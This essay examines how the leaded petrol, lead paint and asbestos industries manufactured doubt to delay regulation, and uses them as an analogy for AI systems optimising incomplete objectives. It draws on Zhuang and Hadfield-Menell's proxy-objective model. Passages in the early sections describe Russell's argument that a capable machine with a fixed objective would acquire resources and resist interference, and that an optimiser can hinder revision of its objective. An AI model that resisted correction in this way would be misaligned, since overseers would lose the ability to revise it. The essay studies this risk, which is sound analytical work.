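# Manufactured doubt: how industries that profited from harm delayed its correction, and what that suggests for AI

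## Incomplete objectives, revision and manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort by an interested party, usually a firm or trade association, to make evidence of harm look weaker or more disputed than it is. The aim is usually to delay a regulation, tax or lawsuit. Cigarette makers are the best-known example. Producers of lead, asbestos and fluorochemicals also paid for research, disputed causation and lobbied while evidence of harm grew, and their products stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings.

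Producers may not have caused all of that delay. Science can be slow even when nobody obstructs it, substitutes take time to develop, governments collect taxes on dangerous products, and customers like buying them. If a ban comes forty years after the first warning, an industry campaign might have caused five of those years or thirty.

The designers of an AI system give it an objective, such as clicks or good ratings from users, that leaves out things people care about. Somebody gains while the objective stays uncorrected, perhaps the developer or the users. A capable enough system might itself gain from staying uncorrected.

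Four terms apply to both the industrial and the AI cases. An *incomplete objective* is a goal that rewards only some of what people value. An *omitted harm* is a harm that the objective does not count, such as brain damage from lead when the objective is a firm's profit. A *revision* is a change to the objective, or to the rules around it, that makes the omitted harm count. A *beneficiary* is anyone who gains while the objective stays unrevised.

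### What manufactured doubt consists of

Researchers wrote about manufactured doubt for years before anyone formally defined it. In *The science of spin* (2021), Goldberg and Vandenberg defined it as deliberately changing or misrepresenting "knowable facts and empirical evidence" in the service of some agenda, which is often financial. They had compared five campaigns, run by the tobacco industry, the coal industry (over black lung disease), the sugar industry (over heart disease), the chemical company Syngenta (over the weedkiller atrazine) and the Marshall Institute, a think tank (over climate change). In their earlier review of the same cases, *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019), they wrote of obscuring harmful effects by manipulating science. Both wordings best fit cases where someone distorts the evidence. The broader definition given at the start also covers a party that shares only true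 findings but selects them to give a false impression of the whole.

Goldberg and Vandenberg counted 28 tactics. All five groups used these:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies over flaws that barely affect the result
- recruiting respected scientists, doctors or politicians to defend the product
- misrepresenting data, for example by cherry-picking or by designing studies to fail
- using absolutist language, such as "junk science" for the other side's work
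- influencing government agencies and laws

Four of the five groups also suppressed incriminating information, and four blamed other causes, as the sugar industry did with dietary fat. Goldberg and Vandenberg infer that the five tactics used by all five groups are the most effective. This inference is weak because they chose famous, well-documented campaigns and had no failed ones to compare them with. A tactic could appear in all five campaigns simply because it takes little money or effort.

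Some methods influence which studies exist and which ones circulate. *Biased production* means funding many studies and publishing only the favourable ones. *Selective sharing* means passing on only the genuine, independent findings that favour one side. Formal models of propaganda treat it separately because it doesn't require interfering with the research itself. Sponsored studies also tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) describes this tendency, known as the *funding effect*. *Product-defence firms* do much of the contesting. They are consultancies that companies hire to dispute evidence against their products before regulators and courts.

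Reed and colleagues argue that companies dispute the science, rather than simply arguing that a rule costs too much, because it is a shortcut to disputing the policy. Health rules rest on evidence, so a company that casts doubt on the evidence never has to argue in public that its sales matter more than preventing cancer. They cite the American Suntanning Association, which reported in 2015 that its lobbying had persuaded the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to remove a website statement linking sunbeds to a 75% increase in melanoma risk.

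Industries have also tried to change the *burden of proof*, the rule for who must show what, harm or safety, before a regulator acts, rather than dispute the studies themselves. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 texts covering eight industries and sorted the conduct they found into five broad strategies and 19 narrower ones. One of the narrower strategies is to try to write a high standard of evidence into regulation, so that an agency needs more proof of harm before it may act. Industries also sought lower evidence requirements where these would let in findings that suited them.

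These lists alone cannot prove that anyone manufactured doubt. Honest scientists routinely criticize study designs, and sometimes another cause really is to blame. Doubt is manufactured because of the purpose behind it, which a researcher often has to infer, as Goldberg and Vandenberg concede. The charge is strong where internal papers show that a company's own staff accepted that the harm was real while its spokesmen denied it. It is much weaker where the only evidence is that the company's conduct matches a list.

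### The firm as an optimiser

A company that rewards its managers for profit has an incomplete objective. The profit figure reflects wages, materials and sales, but not damage to a neighbour's lungs unless a law or a court makes the company pay for it.

In a 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked listeners to imagine the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm. Russell said that its human parts are replaceable, its objective is a stream of profits, it is destroying the world along the way, and "we are unable to stop it". In a John Thornhill column that the NZ Herald reprinted from the Financial Times, Russell made the stronger claim that the industry "has outwitted the rest of the human race". Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence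 and the Problem of Control* credits the idea to a 2019 chapter by the computer scientist Daniel Hillis.

The point about replaceable parts holds up well. Fortune (2026) reported Russell's view that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This is Russell's interpretation of what they want, not their own statement. But the mechanism he describes is common in companies, where one executive's conscience changes little if the board can hire a replacement.

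"Outwitted" is harder to defend. Carroll objected that the industry has no self-awareness and is just doing its job, but Russell's argument requires only competence at the assigned task. The bigger problem is that the industry had help from people who drive to work and heat their homes with gas. They benefit too, and many of them vote against fuel taxes without prompting from an oil company. "Unable to stop it" lumps the producers' resistance together with everyone else's reluctance.

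In this analogy, regulation is how the public revises the objective. A carbon tax includes the omitted harm in the profit calculation, while a ban or an exposure limit keeps profit as the goal but rules out some ways of pursuing it. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell argued that it is silly to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules", as quoted in the World Socialist Movement's summary, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. But the public does not write the rules alone. Companies lobby over them, as all five groups in Goldberg and Vandenberg's comparison did, and an optimiser that helps write its own objective has a way to keep it unchanged.

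Russell expects something similar of machines, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Researchers have studied this tendency in a small formal model called the off-switch game. Human incentives can protect a bad objective even when the machine does nothing to defend it. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019, Russell said that maximising clicks on social media was by then a recognised mistake, and that it continued partly because there was so much money in it.

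### Why a fixed objective eventually does harm

So far the comparison is only an analogy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) express the part about incomplete objectives mathematically.

In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The human cannot list everything that matters, so they give a robot a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, solely to push the proxy as high as possible. "Robot" means any optimiser, and the mathematics allows a reader to substitute a firm.

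If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy leaves out must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score better. The robot needs no hostility to do this, because lowering the omitted attributes frees resources without reducing its score.

Low values for some attributes need not be a disaster, since the gains elsewhere might be worth it. The main theorem gives the conditions under which they are not. Pick any level of human utility, however dreadful, and call it u. The argument then runs as follows:

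1. Among all the possible states in which the human has at least u, find the one with the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute a little and raise a mentioned one. The new state is possible and its proxy score is higher.
3. The new state therefore cannot be among those with utility of at least u, because step 1 already picked the best of them.
4. A robot that pushes the proxy as high as it will go must end up below u.

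Step 1 requires that a best state exists. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad (mathematically, that the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact). Diminishing returns on each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy this assumption. Step 2 requires that the omitted attribute can still fall. If both conditions hold, optimizing *any* fixed proxy that omits something eventually leaves the human worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

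The theorem shows that damage eventually occurs, but not when, and it assumes an optimiser that never stops. A real firm may run out of customers first, and a real harm may reach a point where it can get no worse. Only the direction of the result carries over to firms, which is that gains turn into losses if nobody changes the objective.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed, the ranked stream of posts or videos on a social platform. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The user's attention is finite, so the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

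In a simplified version with round numbers, no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy at first raises utility from 16 to 20, the highest this feed can reach. Continuing in the same way then lowers it. The whole gain is gone by (7, 7, 1, 1), and at the proxy's own optimum users are worse off than before any optimisation. Designers who watched only the proxy would have seen it rise steadily from 2 to 14.1.

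Delay also reduces utility only slightly at first. Moving revenue and engagement from 5 to 6 lowers utility by half a point, while moving them from 6 to 7 lowers it by three and a half. Someone who argues at the peak for waiting a little longer can correctly say that waiting has done almost no harm so far.

The mistake was to leave the proxy unchanged. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, because the optimum for each of the six possible pairs has the same utility, 14.1.

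### Revision and its conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for an incomplete objective is to keep revising it. In their model, the human inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. To choose a new proxy, the human works out the *sensitivity* of each attribute, roughly how much utility one more unit of resources would add if devoted to that attribute. The new proxy includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity.

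In the feed example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so the designers' proxy is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and optimizing the proxy should stop. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the ranking is reversed. The same objective can be sound when it is written and harmful later.

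Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, revision by this rule keeps making the human better off until the sensitivities level out.

The world must not change much between revisions, because the proxy is reliable only near the state for which the human chose it. The amount of change is its speed multiplied by the time between revisions. Suppose the feed moves along the path in the table at one unit of distance a year. The gain peaks after about 6.4 years, when a revision would be perfectly timed, and is gone after about 12.9. At twice the speed, the whole gain is gone by about 6.4 years, so a faster optimiser needs more frequent revisions.

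The robot must also not waste resources. It may reduce diversity only if doing so earns revenue. Without this condition, it could trade a huge loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. A manufacturer that kept a toxic additive when a harmless one worked as well for the same price would break this condition.

Finally, the optimiser must not hinder revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this condition a single sentence, since the robot in their model cannot hinder anything. A firm can, and manufacturing doubt is one way to do it. Doubt lengthens the time between revisions, so it also undermines the condition on speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the human sees the true state of the world before choosing, and manufactured doubt undermines that assumption. For example, a regulator who cannot tell whether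 well-being is at 5 or at 1 does not know which side of the peak the feed is on.

Another remedy in the paper is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes at all, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A cap on emissions works on this principle. But somebody has to know which attributes to protect, and the omitted ones are often those that nobody thought of.

The model also has only one human, with one set of preferences. The public is many people, and some of them benefit when the objective is not revised. A shareholder in a lead company, for example, has different preferences from a child with lead in their blood. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining different people's preferences to future work, but much of the fighting in the industrial cases was about that problem.

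### Four dates for measuring delay

The *lag* is the time from the first credible warning to binding correction. A single number hides too much, because a decade spent finding out whether a substance is harmful differs from a decade spent arguing after the answer is in. Four dates split it up:

1. *First credible warning*: a competent observer puts the harm on record, with a reason that others could have followed up, such as a cluster of poisoned workers or an animal experiment.
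2. *Strong independent evidence*: researchers whom the producer does not pay have shown the harm well enough to convince an informed person with no stake in the answer.
3. *First binding control*: a rule with legal force restricts the product because of this harm, however weakly. A voluntary code does not count.
4. *Full correction*: the rules end the harmful use, or bring exposure down to a level that the authorities defend as acceptable. Some products have never reached this date.

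Manufactured doubt is easiest to detect between the second date and the third, when little honest uncertainty remains. It can also lengthen the other intervals. A producer that hides its own studies delays the second date, and one that wins exemptions delays the fourth.

Each date applies to a particular country. Hindsight biases the first date, because historians look for early warnings about substances that turned out to be dangerous and overlook equally confident warnings about substances that did not. The second date depends on how much proof is considered enough, and producers set out to change that standard.

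## Lead in petrol and paint

Lead poisoning is one of the oldest known industrial diseases. When manufacturers began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, both sides accepted that it could kill. They disagreed about whether small doses spread across a whole population did harm, and about who had to prove it.

### The deaths at Bayway

Petrol that ignites too early makes an engine knock. Knocking limits how far engineers can raise an engine's compression, and so its power and mileage. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped the knocking. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Midgley expected to earn three cents on each gallon sold, or about $36 million a year.

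In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began in February 1923, and in 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to run the business.

That October, workers at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began swatting at insects that weren't there. Some became so violent that hospital staff put them in straitjackets, and five died within days. Others had already died at plants run by GM and the chemical company DuPont. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, later said that counts of the dead ranged from 11 to 15.

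Midgley met the press, poured the fluid over his hands, sniffed it for a minute and blamed the injuries on careless workers. DuPont engineers had visited the refinery a month earlier and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company history that Kovarik quotes.

These men had breathed concentrated vapour in a factory, so their deaths could not settle whether diluted lead from exhaust would hurt people in the street. The evidence on that came from the US Bureau of Mines, which had exposed animals to exhaust under a contract that let GM control the results and their release. The Bureau reported on 31 October 1924 that the danger of lead building up in streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust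 accumulate.

### The 1925 conference

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. Ethyl withdrew the product in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May. Cumming told the delegates that no federal law would let the Public Health Service control the additive even if they found it harmful.

The companies argued that motoring needed lead because nothing else would prevent engine knock, but Kovarik shows from their own papers that this was false. GM had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and four months after the conference Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately that blends with benzol (benzene) were "equal or superior" to leaded petrol.

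It is less clear whether any alternative matched lead on price. Alcohol worked at 10–20% of the fuel, and Ford, a competitor of GM, told one government adviser that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At those prices, the alcohol in a gallon of blend would have cost one to four cents, before subtracting the cost of the petrol it replaced, compared with one cent for lead. Supplying enough alcohol for the whole country would also have been a problem. Still, saying that alcohol was somewhat more expensive and harder to scale up is a much weaker defence of lead than saying that no alternative existed.

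Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom GM had hired the year before, made the argument that lasted. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable material on the basis of opinion. A New York hospital doctor proposed that Ethyl instead keep the petrol off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. Joseph Aub of Harvard also wanted proof of safety first. He calculated that adding lead to all the country's petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year.

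The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states regulated the petrol's distribution and use. The committee acknowledged that it had about seven months and relied on a small group of people, such as garage workers, with fairly brief exposure. It warned that longer use might lead to less obvious chronic disease, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

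The public investigation lapsed. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes Kehoe's advice that the studies should continue at the industry's expense. The Public Health Service accepted this advice. Leaded petrol went back on sale in June 1926. By the early 1970s, American cars were burning at least 200,000 tons of lead a year, four times Aub's figure.

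### Kehoe's argument

Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary, built and equipped the laboratory, and financed most of his research. In 1966, he told the US Senate that his laboratory had done most of the work on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of the additives.

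His case had four steps:

1. Lead is natural. It is in soil, food and water, so every human body has always contained some.
2. The body copes with it, by excreting about as much as it takes in.
3. Lead does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL).
4. The public is far below the threshold.

The evidence for the first step was poor. Kehoe found lead in Dayton factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal constituent of the body. Critics pointed out that these men worked in a plant that contained lead. He then tested villagers in rural Mexico and found lead in them too, but Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that they were eating from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe knew about the glaze and judged its contribution minor.

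For the second step, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, in some cases for years, and compared how much they took in with how much they excreted. He correctly found that the two balanced, but this didn't show that the lead was safe, because a body can excrete as much lead as it absorbs while holding a harmful amount in its bones and blood.

The threshold also did not account for harm without obvious symptoms. Kehoe said he had never seen lead poisoning in anyone whose blood lead was below 80 µg/dL at the onset of illness, before treatment. By "poisoning" he meant illness that a doctor could diagnose, such as colic, palsy or convulsions, so a child who lost a few IQ points would not have counted as a case at any blood level.

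Kehoe combined these claims with his rule on the burden of proof, which Nriagu calls "show me the data". Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb's observation that Ethyl did well under this rule whether or not lead was harmful. Even if it was, sales would continue for the decades needed to prove it, while the public bore the damage. The industry also funded most of the studies that might have proved the harm.

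J. F. Cole, an industry defender, made a serious argument for the rule in 1975. Nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, so a society that demanded such proof would have to give up a great deal. Cole concluded that "ignorance is a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". That would be reasonable if somebody independent were doing the research. Howell and colleagues had asked for a publicly run follow-up of exposed people rather than absolute proof, and a safe product could pass that test.

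### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with no background in medicine, refuted this argument. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, and kept finding too much of it. The excess came from the laboratory's air, water and reagents, and from his own hair. He built a clean room with filtered air and purified chemicals, which let him see how little lead the samples themselves contained. Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, had been measuring everything against a contaminated baseline.

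In 1965, Patterson published his conclusions in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. According to Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from that October, he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead and absorbed it about 30 times as fast. Average blood lead was about 25 µg/dL. The thresholds then in use for poisoning were 50 to 80 µg/dL, only two to three times the average, which was a narrower safety margin than Kehoe described.

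Patterson had no people free of industrial lead to measure, so he inferred the natural level from the proportions of chemically related metals, such as calcium and barium, in people and their surroundings. Kehoe thought this was naive, and it was the part of the paper most open to criticism. The evidence on where modern lead came from was more direct. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow high on Mount Lassen had the same mix of isotopes, while lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had a different one. Patterson's later work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that lead had risen steeply with industry.

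These results refuted the first of Kehoe's four steps. "Normal" had meant both "common" and "natural", and Patterson showed that the common level was about 100 times the natural one. The results also weakened the second step, since humans had not had time to evolve defences against such a recent increase. Patterson argued that harm rises gradually with dose, with no sharp line between healthy and poisoned people, but he had measured only exposure and had no data on illness to prove it.

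Kehoe refereed the paper, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, and recommended publication anyway so that others could demolish it. By Needleman's account, Ethyl representatives then offered Patterson research money on terms that would favour the company, and after he refused, he lost contracts with both the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Needleman was a party to these disputes and relied partly on a letter from Patterson, so this is one side's version.

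Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Its chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked Patterson if it wasn't logical to distinguish natural levels of lead from typical ones. Patterson replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead."

### Needleman's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, tested the threshold. Blood shows only recent exposure, so a child poisoned at two may have a normal blood test at seven. Lead stays in teeth, so he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from about 2,500 primary school children in the Boston area.

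*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, with 100 who had low lead. The cut-offs were 27 parts per million or more for the high-lead group and less than 5.1 for the low-lead group, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on a standard IQ test. They also did worse on tests of attention and processing speech, and teachers rated them markedly lower on nine of 11 items of classroom behaviour. None of the 39 other variables the study examined could explain the differences.

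Needleman's team could not assign lead to children at random, so the families might still have differed in some way the team did not measure. Comparing children at the two ends of the range also shows that there is an effect, but not the lead level at which it begins. Research groups in other countries later found similar effects, which is better evidence than any single study of 158 children.

The industry attacked Needleman personally. In 1982, a scientist who worked with lead companies accused him of manipulating data, and advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991, he faced a federal misconduct inquiry, which Kovarik traces to a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry cleared him. That shows he was honest, but here too the replications matter more for judging whether his conclusion was right.

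### The phase-down and *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The United States was already taking lead out of petrol when Needleman's study appeared. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the rule as new recruits at the EPA, describe how this came about in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009).

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA authority that no federal body had held before. The agency's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. Both the industry and independent scientists attacked the equation because it ignored other sources of lead. The EPA replaced that argument with one based on contaminated dirt and dust, which small children swallow. The criticism was legitimate and improved the rule.

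Other tactics had less to do with the science. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. A delegation told the EPA's administrator that lead was an essential nutrient. Companies warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson count one refinery, small and old, whose owners blamed the rule for its closure.

Much of the resistance came from inside the government, where the departments of health, transportation and commerce all opposed the rule. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some public health scientists feared that a campaign over petrol would draw money away from lead paint, which was plainly killing children. The 1973 oil embargo then made anything that might raise fuel prices look politically impossible. A lawsuit by an environmental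 group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, finally forced a decision.

The EPA issued the rule in December 1973. It required refiners to cut the lead in an average gallon from 2.2 grams to 0.5 grams by 1979, in steps starting in 1975. Ethyl sued, and in January 1975 a panel of three federal appeals judges set the rule aside. The full court reversed the panel on 19 March 1976, by five votes to four.

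The central issue in the case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, was the burden of proof. Ethyl argued in effect that the agency had to show actual harm. The majority held that the Act was precautionary, so the EPA could act on a reasoned judgment of risk without waiting for proof of injury. The court thus rejected, as a matter of law, Kehoe's rule, which had governed leaded petrol for half a century.

Average blood lead in American children under six fell from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Paint and food also contributed less lead over those years, but blood lead closely tracked petrol lead in the United States and elsewhere. A federal ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme with completing the removal of leaded petrol worldwide. Algeria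 was the last country to sell it for cars, and filling stations there stopped in July 2021.

### What else slowed the correction

According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, researchers could not widely measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Aub told the 1925 conference that normal New Englanders had no lead in their urine or stools, probably because his methods could not detect it. Widespread exposure also hid lead's effects. Bridbord and Hanson point out that almost every American child once had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood, so researchers had no unexposed children for comparison until the phase-down was under way.

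But the industry caused part of this problem. Patterson built his clean laboratory to date rocks. If a public health agency had kept funding independent work on lead, as Howell and colleagues advised, it would have had a reason to develop better methods sooner.

Lead also had real benefits. It was a cheap additive that gave motorists more power and saved fuel, which mattered at a time when geologists expected American oil to run out. Even if the Ethyl Corporation had been fully honest, it might have persuaded the government to allow its product in 1926, perhaps with monitoring.

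GM, which had profited from leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. When the Clean Air Act required a 90% cut in pollutants other than lead, GM chose to use catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases with a platinum surface that lead ruins. GM now needed unleaded petrol, so it had a commercial reason to get rid of leaded petrol. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* treats the converter, rather than health, as the reason for lead's removal.

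That goes too far, because there were two rules. One required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol for new cars with converters. The other, the health rule, limited lead in the petrol that older cars burned. Without the health rule, lead would still have disappeared as drivers scrapped their old cars, so the rule mainly made the decline happen sooner. It also protected against a future engine that could burn leaded fuel and still meet the other emissions limits. But five judges and a divided government would probably not have been enough if the carmakers had still sided with Ethyl.

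### Paint

Children take in lead more directly from paint than from petrol, by chewing painted wood and swallowing flakes and dust. In 1904, J. Lockhart Gibson, a doctor in Queensland, traced a series of child poisonings to painted railings and walls. In 1914, doctors in Baltimore described a boy who had died after gnawing the white paint off his crib.

European governments acted early against white lead, the main pigment in lead paint. In 1909, France passed a law to end its use in painting buildings from 1915. In 1921, the International Labour Organization adopted a convention barring it from most interior painting in countries that ratified. Gilbert (2009), in a review of David Michaels's *Doubt Is Their Product*, writes that Europe banned lead paint in the 1920s but the United States took until 1978, and attributes the delay to a lack of public and political will rather than a lack of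 evidence.

This contrast is too simple. Britain never ratified the convention, which had exemptions for places such as railway stations and factories. The convention was meant to protect painters, who mixed and sanded lead paint. A legislature that banned white lead for their sake may not have recognised the danger to toddlers.

American producers had less excuse. Their trade body, the Lead Industries Association, promoted white lead in the 1930s and 1940s, including for use inside homes. In 1943, the Boston doctor Randolph Byers reported lasting behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Kovarik recounts that industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

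Manufacturers adopted a voluntary limit of 1% lead for interior paint in 1955. Congress restricted lead paint in federally supported housing in 1971, and in 1978 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned household paint with more than 0.06% lead. By then, lead paint covered the walls of tens of millions of homes. A group of Californian cities and counties sued the producers to make them pay for its removal. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld the finding that ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams had promoted lead paint for interiors while knowing it endangered children, but only for houses built before 1951. The three companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

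Historians still disagree about what the producers should have known. Peter English, a physician and historian at Duke University, defends them in *Old Paint* (2001), arguing that critics judge the industry by later knowledge. Before the 1950s, doctors thought of childhood lead poisoning as a rare result of chewing cribs and toys. Manufacturers responded by switching to lead-free paint for those items and funding medical research. They accepted the 1955 limit after city health departments found the wider problem in decaying housing.

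Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner in effect reject this standard. In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), they use the industry's own papers to argue that its officials were receiving reports of poisoned children by the 1920s and 1930s. The companies kept advertising lead paint for homes, sometimes with colouring books for children, and later blamed the poisonings on slum housing and negligent parents.

All three historians have worked as expert witnesses in lead litigation, English for the companies and the other two for the plaintiffs. English is persuasive about the ordinary paediatrician of 1935, who might never have seen a case. The argument is a weaker defence of a trade association that collected such cases from across the country, because the association knew more than those doctors did.

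### The size of the harm

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimated how much intelligence Americans have lost to lead. They used national blood surveys and, for the years before the surveys began, inferred blood lead levels from records of petrol use. By their estimate, more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL in early childhood. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person, and the average loss for people born in the late 1960s at roughly six points.

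These totals depend on a curve relating blood lead to IQ, which the researchers applied to the whole population, and on reconstructed exposure for everyone born before the surveys. They also include lead that reached the children's blood from paint and other sources. The totals could be much too high or too low, and the harm would still be enormous. In a 2024 follow-up, the same three researchers attributed 151 million extra cases of mental disorder to Americans' lead exposure, but that estimate is less secure because it assumes the known correlations are causal.

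Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimated that, worldwide in 2019, children under five lost 765 million IQ points because of lead exposure, and 5.5 million adults died from heart disease and stroke caused by it. Nearly every country had stopped selling leaded petrol by then, so current sources such as battery recycling, cookware and contaminated spices matter too.

### The four dates

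For the United States, the dates are as follows.

| | Petrol | Paint |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1914 |
| Strong independent evidence | 1979 | 1943 |
| First binding control | 1973, in force from 1976 | 1971 |
| Full correction | 1996, for road vehicles | 1978 for new household paint; not reached for old paint |

The EPA acted before Needleman had shown harm at everyday levels, so the petrol dates are out of the expected order. Someone who thinks Patterson's work was enough could put the second date at 1965. Either way, most of the lag came before there was strong independent evidence, during the decades when Kehoe's laboratory did most of the research. The first control counts only federal action, so it leaves out the short-lived local bans of 1924.

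For paint, the 28 years between 1943 and 1971 are the hardest for the producers to defend. On English's account, the second date would fall in the 1950s, making the gap shorter by a decade or more. Some cities also acted before Congress, beginning with Baltimore, which banned lead pigment in interior house paint in 1951.

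## Asbestos

Asbestos is the commercial name for a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres withstand heat and can be woven into cloth, so builders, shipyards and carmakers put them into pipe insulation, roofing, floor tiles and brakes. Inhaled fibres cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within two years of diagnosis.

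Defenders of leaded petrol could argue for decades that nobody had shown harm at everyday doses. Asbestos producers lost that argument much sooner, at least about their own workers. By 1930 researchers had established that asbestos caused asbestosis, and by 1955 that it caused lung cancer, but the first broad American ban to survive in court came in 2024.

### From scarred lungs to cancer

In 1918, an American journal described changes in the chest X-rays of 15 people exposed to asbestos. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon afterwards. (Both men later joined a lawsuit to widen the American ban, so they write as advocates as well as scientists.) In 1930, a British study of textile workers concluded that asbestos dust caused asbestosis and that employers could prevent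 the disease. Britain regulated the dust the following year.

American manufacturers almost certainly knew about the disease. In 1930, their trade journal, *Asbestos*, discussed it and reported federal advice to suppress the dust. In 1935, a study of American textile workers found X-ray changes in 87% of those with more than 15 years in the industry. According to the study, engineering could remove up to 75% of the dust, but going further would cost too much.

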